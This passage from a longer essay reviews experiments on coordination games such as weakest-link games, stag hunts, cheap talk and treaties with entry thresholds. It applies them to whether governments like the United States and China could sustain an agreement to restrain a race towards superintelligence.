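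Later data do not support such a confident conclusion. Dal Bó and colleagues also gave their students a mixture of easy and hard games, but with partners they would never meet again. By the last round, a majority of students cooperated in only 7 of the 16 games. The Austrian pupils mostly played safe in pairs and nearly always did so in groups of five. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2011) reports that earlier weakest-link experiments showed "overwhelmingly" that people fail to reach the best equilibrium, especially in larger groups.

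That study also found a remedy that fits Devetag and Ortmann's view. When players could choose whom to interact with, even large groups reached the best outcome, and they gained 40 to 60% more than groups without that choice. Rival states would struggle to copy this, because a government cannot avoid the consequences of another country's superintelligence the way a player can avoid an unreliable neighbour. In *Measuring "Group Cohesion" to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships in Team Production* (2022), Gächter, Starmer and Tufano find that groups whose members feel close to each other do much better in weakest-link games, but Washington and Beijing lack that closeness.

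Counting failures across experiments cannot settle the dispute, because the experimenters choose the payoffs. The safe choice was risk-dominant in 14 of the 18 sets of payoffs that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled. A researcher who picked easier games would find far more cooperation without learning anything new about people. Devetag and Ortmann say that a conclusive answer would need payoffs taken from real situations, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

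The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people often fail to cooperate when they can neither talk nor watch each other, cooperating alone would leave them worse off, and they are either strangers or members of a large group with a strict rule. Pairs who keep the same partner often succeed even without talking. An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore start from a better position than one that depended on every capable country and company, provided that the two could hold back everyone else.

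## Experiments in which players can watch each other

The students in those experiments chose without seeing one another's choices, whereas governments with satellites and inspectors would see at least some of what their partners were doing. How much that helps depends on when they see it and how much they see. With after-the-fact visibility, players learn what the others chose only when the round is over and the payoffs are final, so they can use the information only in the next round. With real-time visibility, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms had when news was instant, they can respond before the round ends. Either kind can be full, where players see the whole group's choices, or partial, where they see only a few members' choices or the group's lowest choice.

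### Sixty seconds to choose

Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, ran the most direct test of whether cooperation can fail in plain sight. They put 180 students at Chapman University in California into groups of six that stayed together for ten rounds of a weakest-link game. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

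0.60 + 0.25 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (the student's own effort).

Each student earned $1.65 if all six chose 7, and $0.75 if all six chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.15. The game was slightly easier than van Huyck and colleagues' original, because choosing one number higher was worthwhile once the chance that all the others had chosen at least that number exceeded 40%, rather than 50%.

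Effort started at 1 in every round. Students then had 60 seconds to move it up or down as often as they liked, and only the final level counted. In ten of the groups, each student could watch all five others throughout. In another ten, the students formed a ring and each could watch only the two nearest neighbours. In the last ten, students couldn't see each other's choices until the round ended. All 30 groups then saw everyone's final choice, so the experiment measured the effect of also being able to watch choices in real time.

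| | Watched all five others | Watched two neighbours | Saw choices only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reached the best equilibrium | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average lowest effort, rounds 1–10 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Average lowest effort, rounds 6–10 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Wasted effort (the group's total above its lowest level) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Average earnings (maximum $16.50) | $12.37 | $10.00 | $8.59 |

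Eight successes against five is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The difference in average lowest effort is stronger evidence. Groups with full real-time visibility had a higher average than groups that saw choices only afterwards, and a gap that large would occur less than 2% of the time if the visibility made no difference. A student could guarantee earnings of $7.50 by choosing 1 in every round. On average, students who saw choices only afterwards earned $1.09 above that amount, and those who could watch everyone earned $4.87 above it.

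One group shows how watching helped. Within 11 seconds of the first round starting, five of its six students had gone up to 7. The sixth stayed at 1, and after about 20 seconds many of the others began to come back down. Much the same happened in the second and third rounds. In the fourth, the sixth student went up to 7 after ten seconds, and the group stayed at the best equilibrium until the end. The other five lost nothing in their three failed attempts because they returned to 1 before time ran out. If they had been unable to see each other's choices, each failed attempt would have cost each of them 60 cents.

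Two of the ten groups that could watch everyone still failed, apparently because a single person in each cut effort shortly before the deadline. Nobody could gain by doing this while the rest stayed at 7, so the most likely motive is fear that someone else was about to cut theirs, although confusion or spite would look the same. The others could see the cut but often had too little time to respond. These two groups wasted about as much effort as the average group that saw nothing until the round ended.

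Cooperation can fail even when everyone can see it, but it usually succeeded under these conditions. The other two versions of the experiment are much better evidence that visible cooperation often fails.

### Why a neighbour's effort is hard to read

The groups in rings did no better at raising their lowest effort than the groups that saw choices only afterwards. Deck and Nikiforakis had expected the ring to pass information along, because a student whose neighbour chose a high effort could infer that the neighbour's other neighbour was probably doing the same, and so on around the circle.

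Call the six students A to F, in order around the ring, so A can see only B and F. Suppose D is still at 1 and the other five are at 7. C and E can see D, and may be staying at 7 to encourage D to move up. A sees a 7 on either side, as A would if all six were cooperating. If C and E give up on D near the deadline, B and F will notice first, and A may have no time to react. A therefore has some reason to drop out early, even when both neighbors are at 7. The others may guess this, which gives them a reason to drop out too.

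This happened in one group's fourth round, after all six students had reached 7. With three seconds left, one student cut effort. Both neighbours followed, and then their neighbours reacted. When time ran out, four of the six were down to 1, and the student furthest from the one who cut first had not had time to move. The group came close to full cooperation twice more and lost it in a similar way.

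These last-second panics were common at first in every group with real-time visibility. In the second half of the experiment, they mostly died out in groups with full visibility but continued in the rings. In those later rounds, eight of the ten ring groups had at least one member who cut effort in the last ten seconds although everyone in view had settled on the same higher level, compared with only two of the ten groups with full visibility.

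Watching two neighbours reduced wasted effort from 8.1 to 4.8. It helped students avoid choosing a high effort when someone else chose a low one, but it did not make the group as a whole more cooperative. A partial view of the other parties might give a government the same protection without helping to keep an agreement together.

"The Impact of Information Provision on Agglomeration Bonus Performance" (2014), by Simanti Banerjee and three colleagues, reports an experiment on a scheme that pays neighbouring landowners a bonus for conserving adjoining land. Some players learned the past choices of only their direct neighbours, while others also learned those of their neighbours' neighbours. Players with the extra information were more likely to reach the better equilibrium, but it only delayed the shift to the safer one.

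The evidence that full real-time visibility helps is also mixed. In *A minimum effort coordination game experiment in continuous time* (Leng, Friesen and colleagues, 2017), players could again change their effort freely for 60 seconds. Showing them everyone's effort raised the average. The lowest effort was also substantially higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Experiments on games where players can gain by cheating suggest that the number of players matters here too. Deck and Nikiforakis cite a study by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea in which pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in continuous time and cooperated almost as much as they could. When four people contributed to a shared fund, *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment* found that continuous time made much less difference. With only two players watching each other, each knows at once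 who has moved. This is another point in favour of an agreement between the United States and China alone.

### Learning only after the round

Studies have found conflicting effects from showing players each other's choices after each round. Most compare groups whose members see every individual choice with groups that see only the lowest. Berninghaus and Ehrhart (2000), in *Coordination and information*, found that information about others' choices had a crucial effect on players' behavior, and that fuller information reduced coordination failure. But in earlier experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues, showing large groups the full list of choices sped up the decline.

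*Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) suggests why both can be right. Groups of four played 30 rounds as employees of an imaginary firm, each choosing to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. In some groups, the reward for a higher group minimum was low for the first ten rounds and then rose. At the low reward, moving from 0 to 10 hours made sense only for a player who thought each of the other three was at least 94% likely to do the same, assuming they chose independently. At the higher reward, the required likelihood fell to 79%.

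In the first ten rounds, it made no difference whether players could see everyone's effort or only the group's minimum. When the reward rose, many players in both kinds of group immediately worked more. Effort then fell back in the groups that saw only the minimum, but kept rising in the groups that saw everything.

Seeing everyone's effort after each round helped by making the players who had moved first more patient, which gave the others time to catch up. A player at 40 hours who learns only that the minimum is still 0 cannot tell whether one colleague is holding back or all three are. If only one is, waiting another round may be worth the loss. Players above the minimum tended to lower their effort in both kinds of group, but by 75% more on average when they saw only the minimum. Players at the minimum raised their effort slightly in both.

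Two experiments by Giovanna Devetag, both with groups of seven and 14 rounds, point to another condition. The first, reported in *Precedent Transfer in Coordination Games* (2001), used a weakest-link game and displayed every choice after each round. Of the 11 groups that began with this game, none reached the best equilibrium and ten finished with a lowest choice of 1. To test whether the display mattered, Devetag compared these groups with another team's groups, which had seen only the minimum, and found no difference after the first round. A comparison across laboratories is weaker evidence than one within a single experiment, but it isn't needed to show that groups can fail even when they see every choice.

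The second experiment, reported in Devetag's *Coordination and Information in Critical Mass Games*, changed the payoffs. A player who chose the number 5, for example, earned 5 points if at least five people chose it and nothing otherwise. With the full display, seven of 12 groups reached the best equilibrium, where all seven players choose 7. In a version that paid more as more people chose the same number, nine of 12 did. None of the ten groups that saw less reached it. Several of the successful groups climbed one number at a time, as if they had agreed to.

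| Experiment | Players per group | Effect of seeing every choice after the round |
|---|---|---|
| Van Huyck and colleagues | 14–16 | Faster decline |
| Devetag, weakest-link game | 7 | No clear effect, and almost every group ended at the worst outcome |
| Brandts and Cooper, low reward | 4 | None |
| Brandts and Cooper, after the reward rose | 4 | Higher effort, growing over time |
| Devetag, critical-mass game | 7 | 7 of 12 groups reached the best outcome, against 0 of 10 with less information |

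What the players saw is probably part of the explanation. In a group of 15, the full list nearly always contains several low numbers, so a hopeful player learns that several people would have to raise theirs. In a group of four, the list may show that only one person would have to.

How much a player gives up by setting an example also matters. In the critical-mass game, players who had just earned nothing could choose 7 as a signal while giving up very little, and they did so more often than players who had earned something. The safe number in that game was also worth only 1 point, compared with 7 for full cooperation. In van Huyck and colleagues' game, the safe number guaranteed more than half of the maximum, so anyone who tried to lead gave up a decent income.

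These differences don't explain everything. Five of Deck and Nikiforakis's ten groups of six reached the best equilibrium when players could see each other's choices only afterwards, while none of Devetag's eleven groups of seven did in the weakest-link game. One extra player seems too small a difference to explain the gap.

Experiments disagree about whether more frequent feedback helps groups coordinate. In 1998 Berninghaus and Ehrhart divided the same total stakes into 10, 30 or 90 rounds. One group in six reached the best equilibrium with 10 rounds, three in six with 30, and five in six with 90. Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, tested this again with 78 groups of four, whose members learned only the group's lowest choice. Three of 38 groups succeeded in ten rounds and four of 40 in 50 rounds, and lowering the stakes per round made no difference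 either. The later experiment was much larger, though effort also cost more relative to its reward. If its result holds, monthly reports on whether an agreement has been broken somewhere would help little more than yearly ones unless they also showed who was complying.

### Seeing is not the same as common knowledge

In Deck and Nikiforakis's groups with full visibility, each student saw everyone's effort and knew from the instructions that everyone else saw it too. The design does not separate the effects of these two advantages, but theory gives a reason to think the second matters.

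Ariel Rubinstein showed this in "The Electronic Mail Game" (1989). In a version adapted to the two governments, there are two equally likely cases. In one, racing is better whatever the other side does. In the other, the governments are in the original stag hunt, where each needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. Only A learns which case is true. If it is the stag hunt, A's computer sends B a message, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

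If B receives nothing, there is a 99% chance that A knows racing is better, so B races. Suppose instead that A's message went out but no confirmation came back. Either the message or the confirmation got lost, and the message is slightly more likely to be the one lost, because a confirmation can go missing only if the message arrived. A therefore puts the chance that B received the message at just under 50%, which is less than the two-thirds A needs, so A races. If B received the first message but no reply to its confirmation, it sees the same odds that A received the confirmation, so it races too. The same reasoning applies at every later step. On average 99 messages arrive before one goes missing, so both governments usually know that they are in a stag hunt, and know that the other knows, yet they still race.

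As with the small private errors discussed earlier, this failure occurs only if each side must be at least about 50% sure that the other will restrain. If A needed to be only 40% sure that B would restrain, A would restrain after sending the first message, and B would restrain after receiving it. Anything that makes restraining alone less harmful to the side that does it, such as the ability to restart quickly, therefore also reduces the need for common knowledge.

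Rubinstein found it hard to believe that somebody who saw 17 messages on the screen would still play safe. Tomasz Strzalecki later showed that players who reason only a limited number of steps ahead can cooperate once enough messages have arrived. Real officials surely reason more like those players, but they do seem to care about the first few steps.

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Sultan Haque and Steven Pinker tested how people's knowledge of what a partner knows affects their willingness to cooperate in "The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge" (2014). Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner also tried. Some knew about the larger profit but not whether their partner did. Others learned from a messenger that their partner knew too, and still others heard about it over a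 loudspeaker that both partners could hear. People were most willing to take the risk after the loudspeaker announcement, even though both partners also knew about the larger profit in the messenger version.

The announcement was about the payoffs rather than anyone's conduct, so it is only indirect evidence about monitoring. A weakest-link experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2009) had a similar result. Players left advice for those who replaced them, and Deck and Nikiforakis report that groups were most likely to succeed when the advice was public and everyone knew that everyone had it.

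### Inspections, sensors and spies

Periodic inspections report on what has already happened, but they work more like real-time visibility if they find a violation while the other parties can still respond. In the experiments with after-the-fact visibility, players got the news only after the payoffs were final. In Gan's example, the time available to respond shrinks from 12 months to less than nine over the first year of a pause. A yearly inspection would therefore be barely in time at first and could easily be too late by the second year.

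Continuous monitoring of data centres with cameras and sensors comes closest to Deck and Nikiforakis's full visibility if every party receives the same data and knows that the others do. If each country can see only the sites of a few others, the arrangement is closer to the ring. Even the best sensors would show less than the students' screens, which displayed effort as a single number that nobody could hide. Sensors at declared sites reveal nothing about undeclared chips or about research that needs few chips.

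The students' panics came in the last seconds before the deadline, when it was too late to respond to a cut. The parties to an AI agreement would face a similar moment as a scheduled restart approached, or when a rival seemed close to a decisive lead. An agreement with no fixed end date would avoid only the first of these.

Private intelligence resembles the neighbours' view, but with errors. A government that learns from a spy that its rival is complying may be reassured, but the rival doesn't know this and may still fear a nervous reaction. Governments are also reluctant to share these findings because that can expose the source. Cooperation is still possible with private information. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in three versions, seeing each other's past choices either accurately, through a noisy public signal,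 or through noisy private signals. They sustained cooperation in all three, using different strategies in each. But they could learn by trial and error over many rounds, which two governments racing towards superintelligence may not be able to do.

An inspectorate that published the same findings to all parties at the same moment would be closer to the loudspeaker. It would also share bad news this way. Every government would learn at once of a suspicious reading that one government might otherwise have checked quietly, and each would know that the others were deciding how to respond.

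## Communication, binding promises and entry thresholds

Inspectors can report what a government has done, but the other side largely has to take the government's word about its plans. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind no one and don't directly affect payoffs. Players can always ignore such messages, so in theory every equilibrium that exists without talk still exists with it.

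A message can still matter if it changes beliefs. Suppose two governments face the original stag hunt payoffs, so each will restrain only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. A is 60% sure of B, and then B promises to restrain. If B would always make this promise when it intended to restrain, and half the time when it intended to race, A's confidence rises to 75% and A restrains. A's confidence would still reach two-thirds if B made the promise three times out of four when it intended to race. But if B would make the promise whatever it intended, A learns nothing from it and stays at 60%.

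The promise may also change what B wants to do. If B expects A to believe the promise, B does best by keeping it, because B gets 4 from restraining alongside A and 3 from racing. Economists call such a promise self-committing.

### Aumann's objection

Aumann thought A would learn nothing from B's promise to cooperate, because B would make it whatever B intended. His objection applies whenever a player who plays safe gets a higher payoff if its partner cooperates than if its partner also plays safe, since even a player who intends to play safe then has a reason to promise cooperation.

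| Game | Playing safe while the partner cooperates | Both play safe | Would a player who means to play safe gain by promising to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's game | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| The stag hunt between two governments | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Cooper and colleagues' 1992 experiment | 800 | 800 | No |
| Game 1 in Battalio and colleagues' 2001 experiment | 35 | 40 | No, it would lose |

AI restraint is like the first two games. A government that intends to race would nearly always want its rival to stop, so it would gladly promise to stop too.

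Joseph Farrell thought Aumann's argument was compelling if a player has already chosen its move when it speaks. But he thought a player that speaks before choosing may well do what it said it would.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas with students in Barcelona who played ten rounds with changing partners. In each pair, one student ticked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a form, and the other read it before choosing. The payoffs gave players who meant to play safe a reason to lie. Cooperating made sense only if a player was at least 67% to 87.5% sure that the partner would cooperate too. In another version, the sender chose a move before filling in the form, and the receiver knew this.

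| | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises that senders kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before the sender's choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, message after the sender's choice | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before the sender's choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

So Aumann was wrong about these students when they sent their message before choosing. They nearly always told the truth even though lying could have benefited them, and the required confidence made almost no difference. When they chose before sending the message, results varied greatly between groups. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon played safe almost throughout, and two remained mixed. On Charness's most cautious statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from those without messages.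 Standard game theory does not account for such an effect of timing. Zultan (2013) later tried to explain it by modelling the sender as two selves, one that acts and one that signals.

A government that receives a promise usually can't tell whether the other side made it before or after deciding what to do. If the other side has already funded a secret programme, its promise resembles a form that a student filled in after choosing. Students in the prisoner's dilemma broke nine out of ten promises when they gained by cheating, which is also a reason not to rely on diplomacy alone. A pledge to restrain AI is worth little until monitoring or sanctions remove the gain from cheating.

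### One speaker or two

The best-known evidence that communication helps players cooperate comes from a 1992 experiment by Cooper and his colleagues. In its last 11 rounds, both players cooperated in 0% of pairs without messages, 53% when one player could send a message, and 90% when both could. Players who planned to play safe had nothing to gain by lying in this game. When Charness repeated the one-way version, 20 of the 23 senders who played safe had said they would.

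Two-way communication worked much less well when players could gain by lying. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton tested a version of Aumann's game with a required confidence of 87.5%. Players promised to cooperate 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not talk. Even after both had promised, they cooperated only half the time, compared with 96% when the same team repeated the 1992 game. Aumann's objection therefore seems to have some force, although talking still more than doubled cooperation.

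Yet when Charness used Clark and colleagues' payoffs with one-way written messages, every sender promised to cooperate, and 84% of pairs did. He suggests that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, or that people may trust a handwritten form more than a message on a screen. He also notes that the groups of students may have differed, and his data can't separate these explanations.

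One speaker may also be better than two when the parties disagree about which agreement they want. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, and neither knew how strong the other's preference was. Players told the truth about 80% of the time whether one or both could speak, but they earned more when only one could. Two governments that want to cap AI at different levels might do better if one made a proposal and the other responded.

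In "Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?" (2002), John Duffy and Nick Feltovich let some players receive a message from their partner and others see what their partner had done before. Devetag and Ortmann report that, in the stag hunt, messages helped players coordinate more than seeing past actions did. However, the payoffs gave players no reason to lie, while rival AI developers do have one.

### Promises in larger groups

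Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, tested cheap talk in van Huyck and colleagues' weakest-link game. Groups of nine played eight rounds. Before each round, every player announced a number from 1 to 7, and the screen showed how many players had announced each number. After the round, players learned only the lowest number chosen.

About 80% of players chose 7 in the first round, with or without messages, but those who could talk were less likely to give up later. By the end, most members were choosing 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four without. With so few groups, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Average earnings over the eight rounds were $7.60 with messages and $4.43 without. A player could have earned $5.60 by always choosing 1, so the silent groups and two of the groups that talked earned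 less by trying to cooperate.

Counting a majority at 7 as success is generous when one low choice spoils everyone's result. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* reports that only one of the eight groups had all nine members at 7 in every round. This is partly because players didn't always keep their promises. In the first round, 86% of those who announced 7 chose it. That rate would be reassuring for a player with one partner, but if eight others have all promised 7 and each keeps the promise independently with that probability, the chance that all eight do is only about 30%.

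In the two groups that failed, many players kept announcing 7 and then choosing a lower number, so their announcements gradually lost their meaning. Others announced 1 and chose it, perhaps because they did not want to mislead anyone.

How a group receives a message can matter as much as its content. In the advice experiment by Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, each player was also paid a sum equal to their successor's earnings, and so had good reason to give honest advice. Yet newcomers reached the best outcome only when each received a written copy of all the advice and the experimenter also read it aloud.

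Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit replaced the advice with a non-binding instruction from the experimenter to choose the highest number. It worked when groups stayed together and the experimenter read it aloud. When the membership changed every round, the instruction failed even when read aloud, and players reached the best outcome only with a bonus for success. Pairs need less help, and in a stag hunt experiment they cite, more than 90% of pairs followed such an instruction.

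Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Aflagah, Bernard and Viceisza found in *Cheap Talk and Coordination in the Lab and in the Field* that farmers in Senegalese cooperatives sold more of their crop collectively when they learned how much the other members intended to sell.

Talk can also restore cooperation in games where players could gain by cheating, provided that future rounds give them enough reason not to. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), groups of four played a repeated game in which each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. They hardly cooperated until the experimenters let them chat before each game, and then cooperation became almost complete. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was barely an equilibrium, and chat did not help much. Cooperation is also barely an equilibrium when an agreement has only the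 minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating in Gan's model, so its members should not count on summit meetings to make up for thin inspections.

### When the rival might be determined to race

So far, the players have known each other's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments that do not. Each decides whether to build new weapons, and only it knows what it would have to give up to build them, in money or other aims. A government that would give up very little will arm whatever the other does. Thomas Schelling described in 1960 how a small fear of such a rival could grow into a vicious circle, and Baliga and Sjöström work out when this happens.

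Here is an example with invented numbers. A government loses 10 if it is unarmed while its rival arms, and gains 0.08 from being the only one armed. Its cost of arming, *c*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, and the two governments' costs are independent. A's payoffs are:

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 0 | −10 |
| A arms | 0.08 − *c* | −*c* |

Only a government with a cost below 0.08 is determined to arm, and the chance of that is 1%. The other 99% are in a stag hunt. But a government facing a 1% chance of being left unarmed will arm if its own cost is below about 0.18, which raises the share that arms to 2.2%. At a 2.2% risk, the cutoff rises to 0.30 and the share to 3.8%. Each step adds governments with slightly higher costs, and the share reaches 100% within 14 steps. The only equilibrium is an arms race, even though both governments are almost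 certainly peaceful.

Rare temptations did no such damage in van Damme and Carlsson's story of hunters who run into hares independently. They do here because governments vary in how reluctant they are to arm, so the prospect that some will arm gives slightly more reluctant ones a reason to arm too. Baliga and Sjöström's condition for the spread to reach everyone is that, for every cost of arming *c*, the probability of a cost below *c* is at least *c* divided by the loss from being left unarmed. If all governments except the determined 1% had costs above 0.2, the spread would stop at once. It could also stop if one government's cost were public and high enough, because its rival would then have no reason to fear it. For AI, the cost of racing includes the danger of losing control of the technology, so a government that showed convincingly how much it feared that danger might calm its rival.

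To examine whether talk can stop the spread of arming, Baliga and Sjöström construct an equilibrium in which governments send different messages, even though each wants its rival to stay unarmed. Before choosing whether to arm, each government says "Dove" or "Hawk". Governments with high costs of arming say Dove sincerely. Those with the lowest costs also say Dove, but arm anyway. Those in between say Hawk. If both say Hawk, neither arms, and if only one does, both arm. If both say Dove, only those with the lowest costs arm.

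The governments in between send Hawk instead of the soothing Dove message because they care most about matching their rival, and after a Hawk message they know what the rival will do. By being candid, they remove a link from the chain. In the example, their costs are between about 1.1 and 1.6. After an exchange of Doves, a government with a higher cost sees a 15% chance that its rival is insincere, so it expects to lose about 1.5 by staying unarmed. It still doesn't arm, because arming would cost it slightly more than that, even after the small gain from possibly being the only one armed.

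Their equilibrium conditions give the following probabilities for the example. In the second row, the gain from being the only one armed falls to 0.0008, which makes determined governments a hundred times rarer.

| Chance that a government is determined to arm | Both arm, without talk | Both arm, with talk | Only one arms, with talk | Neither arms, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 13% | 22% | 65% |
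| 0.01% | 100% | 1% | 4% | 95% |

Talk therefore prevents most races but leaves some governments defenceless against an insincere Dove. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is Hitler, who in 1935 signed a naval accord limiting the German fleet to 35% of Britain's without intending to respect it. They also show only that such an equilibrium exists. In another equilibrium, every government ignores the messages and arms, and real governments may find it hard to settle on a convention under which two threats lead to peace. If many governments are determined to race, the result gives no reason to expect that talk will prevent one.

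### Choices that become binding

A promise is more convincing if the speaker can't easily take it back. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) analyse games in which players prepare their moves before a deadline. Players can change their prepared moves only at random moments, and the last one each player prepared takes effect at the deadline. Early on, a prepared move is little more than a message, because the player will probably get another chance to change it, but it becomes a commitment as the deadline approaches and another chance becomes less likely.

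In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) tested a preparation phase of this kind in the weakest-link game. Theory predicts that this phase makes the best equilibrium the only outcome, which cheap talk never does. Subjects earned significantly more with gradual commitment than without it, and coordinated better than subjects who used various forms of non-binding communication.

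A simplified case shows what a binding promise adds to an announcement. Suppose both governments have prepared to race, and A gets one last chance to change its move. If A switches to restraint and B later gets a chance to respond, B will switch too, because it can see that A is committed and its own payoff is 4 if it restrains and 3 if it races. Switching therefore gives A a payoff of 4 if B gets that chance and 0 if it doesn't, compared with 2 if both race. A should switch if B is at least 50% likely to get a chance to respond. A needs to know B's payoffs but does not need to trust its intentions. If A had only announced that it would restrain, B would have had to guess whether A meant it.

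The students in Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment could also revise their choices, but they could do so until the last second, when they panicked. Players who get only occasional chances to revise can't count on being able to back out at the end.

Small steps limit what a player can lose by committing first. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) tested the idea that people contribute more to a shared fund if they can commit a little at a time, because nobody then has to get far ahead of the others. AI developers might take a comparable step by handing some of their chips to a custodian who must keep them for a year. Neither side could reverse that step overnight, and each would lose only a little if the other did not follow.

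### Agreements that bind only once enough parties have joined

A government can also make its commitment conditional on those of others. If two governments each say "I will stop if you stop," both can keep their word without ever stopping. Amodei's support for a pause that includes China has this form and binds no one. A treaty solves this problem with an entry threshold, under which the limits take effect for every signatory on the same day, once *k* parties have joined.

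Suppose A and B again have the original stag hunt payoffs, and a treaty takes effect only if both sign. Assume for now that both comply once it takes effect. Until then, both race and each gets 2.

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| A does not sign | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Without the threshold, a party that joined alone got 0, and A had to be two-thirds sure that B would join. With it, A gets 2 if it signs alone, the same as if it hadn't signed. Signing can only help, so the required confidence falls to zero. Neither party signing is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because any chance that B will sign makes signing worthwhile for A. If signing lowered A's payoff by 0.1 for political reasons, A would need to be 5% sure that B would sign.

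The threshold would work equally well in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone has a payoff of 5, because a party that refuses to sign keeps the treaty from taking effect and so can't take advantage of the other's restraint.

This all assumes that the parties comply. Once the treaty takes effect, they are back in the original stag hunt, where a party that restrains alone gets 0 and each must be at least two-thirds sure that the other will restrain. Aumann's objection also applies again. A party that signs and then races gets 3 if its partner restrains and 2 if it doesn't, which is never worse than the 2 it would get by refusing to sign. Because signing carries no risk until others join, it is no better evidence of good intentions than a promise. The threshold makes it safe to join, but complying afterward is safe only if violations are detected quickly and the response to them is credible.

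A withdrawal clause raises the same problem, except that the departing party announces its exit. Six months' notice gives the other parties time to restart their programmes, but only if the departing party keeps to the limit and admits inspectors until the notice expires.

With more than two parties, the entry threshold also has to be high enough. In an example with three states, a state that restrains gets 4 if both others restrain, 1 if only one other does, and 0 if neither does. A state that races gets 3 if both others restrain and 2 otherwise. Each state thinks the other two are equally likely to join and will decide independently.

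| Rule | Confidence needed in each of the other two states |
|---|---|
| Joining binds a state at once | 73% |
| The treaty takes effect when two have joined | 67% |
| The treaty takes effect when all three have joined | 0% |

With three states, an entry threshold of two barely helps, because a state that joins may be bound with one partner while the third races ahead, which leaves the two members worse off than if all three had raced. Joining is safe only if the threshold is high enough that the members' restraint is worthwhile even if every other state stays out.

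But a higher threshold makes it more likely that the treaty never takes effect. If 15 states are each 90% likely to join, independently, a treaty that requires all of them has a 21% chance of taking effect, while one that requires only 12 has a 94% chance. All 15 may keep racing until the last required state signs, and a state that knows it is indispensable can hold out for concessions. With a threshold of 12, up to three states may stay outside the treaty, free to race and under no duty to admit inspectors. The drafters could release every member from the limits if an outsider crossed them. That would reduce what the members stood to lose, but any one outsider could then end the whole agreement.

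## How past outcomes and gradual growth shape later coordination

A treaty with an entry threshold makes it safe to join, but each member still has to guess whether the others will comply. The obvious guide is what the others did last time. If two governments both expect the last outcome to repeat, each does best by repeating its own part. Their expectation then proves correct, which gives both more reason to rely on it in the next round. This happens whether both raced or both showed restraint.

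### Two paths from almost the same start

Vincent Crawford modelled this kind of behaviour in "Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games" (1995). In his model, players move part of the way from their own last choice towards the group's last result. They also make random errors, which shrink as the players gain experience.

A similar rule can describe the confidence of two governments that have the original stag hunt payoffs, so that each restrains only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. Suppose that each government moves its confidence a quarter of the way towards 100% when it sees its partner restrain, and a quarter of the way towards zero when it sees its partner race. The next table follows one pair of governments that start out 70% sure of each other and another pair that start out 64% sure.

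| Round | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70%, both restrain | 64%, both race |
| 2 | 78%, both restrain | 48%, both race |
| 3 | 83%, both restrain | 36%, both race |
| 4 | 87%, both restrain | 27%, both race |
| 5 | 91%, both restrain | 20%, both race |

All four governments began by thinking their partner would probably show restraint. By the fifth round, each government in the second pair has good reason to think its partner probably won't, although the only evidence is that the partner has raced because of its own doubts.

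With these numbers, trust is easier to lose than to rebuild. A government that is completely sure its partner will restrain keeps restraining after one lapse, which lowers its confidence to 75%. A second lapse in a row lowers it to 56%, and the government starts racing. If its confidence has fallen to zero, the partner has to restrain alone for four rounds before the government joins in. The partner gets 0 instead of 2 in each of those rounds, and then needs four rounds of joint restraint to recover what it lost.

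In larger groups, the effect of the errors Crawford describes depends on the rule that sets players' earnings. In a weakest-link game, one player's low choice becomes the group's result, and the others move towards it in the next round. In a median game, errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, so the group tends to stay where it began.

### The first round's hold over later ones

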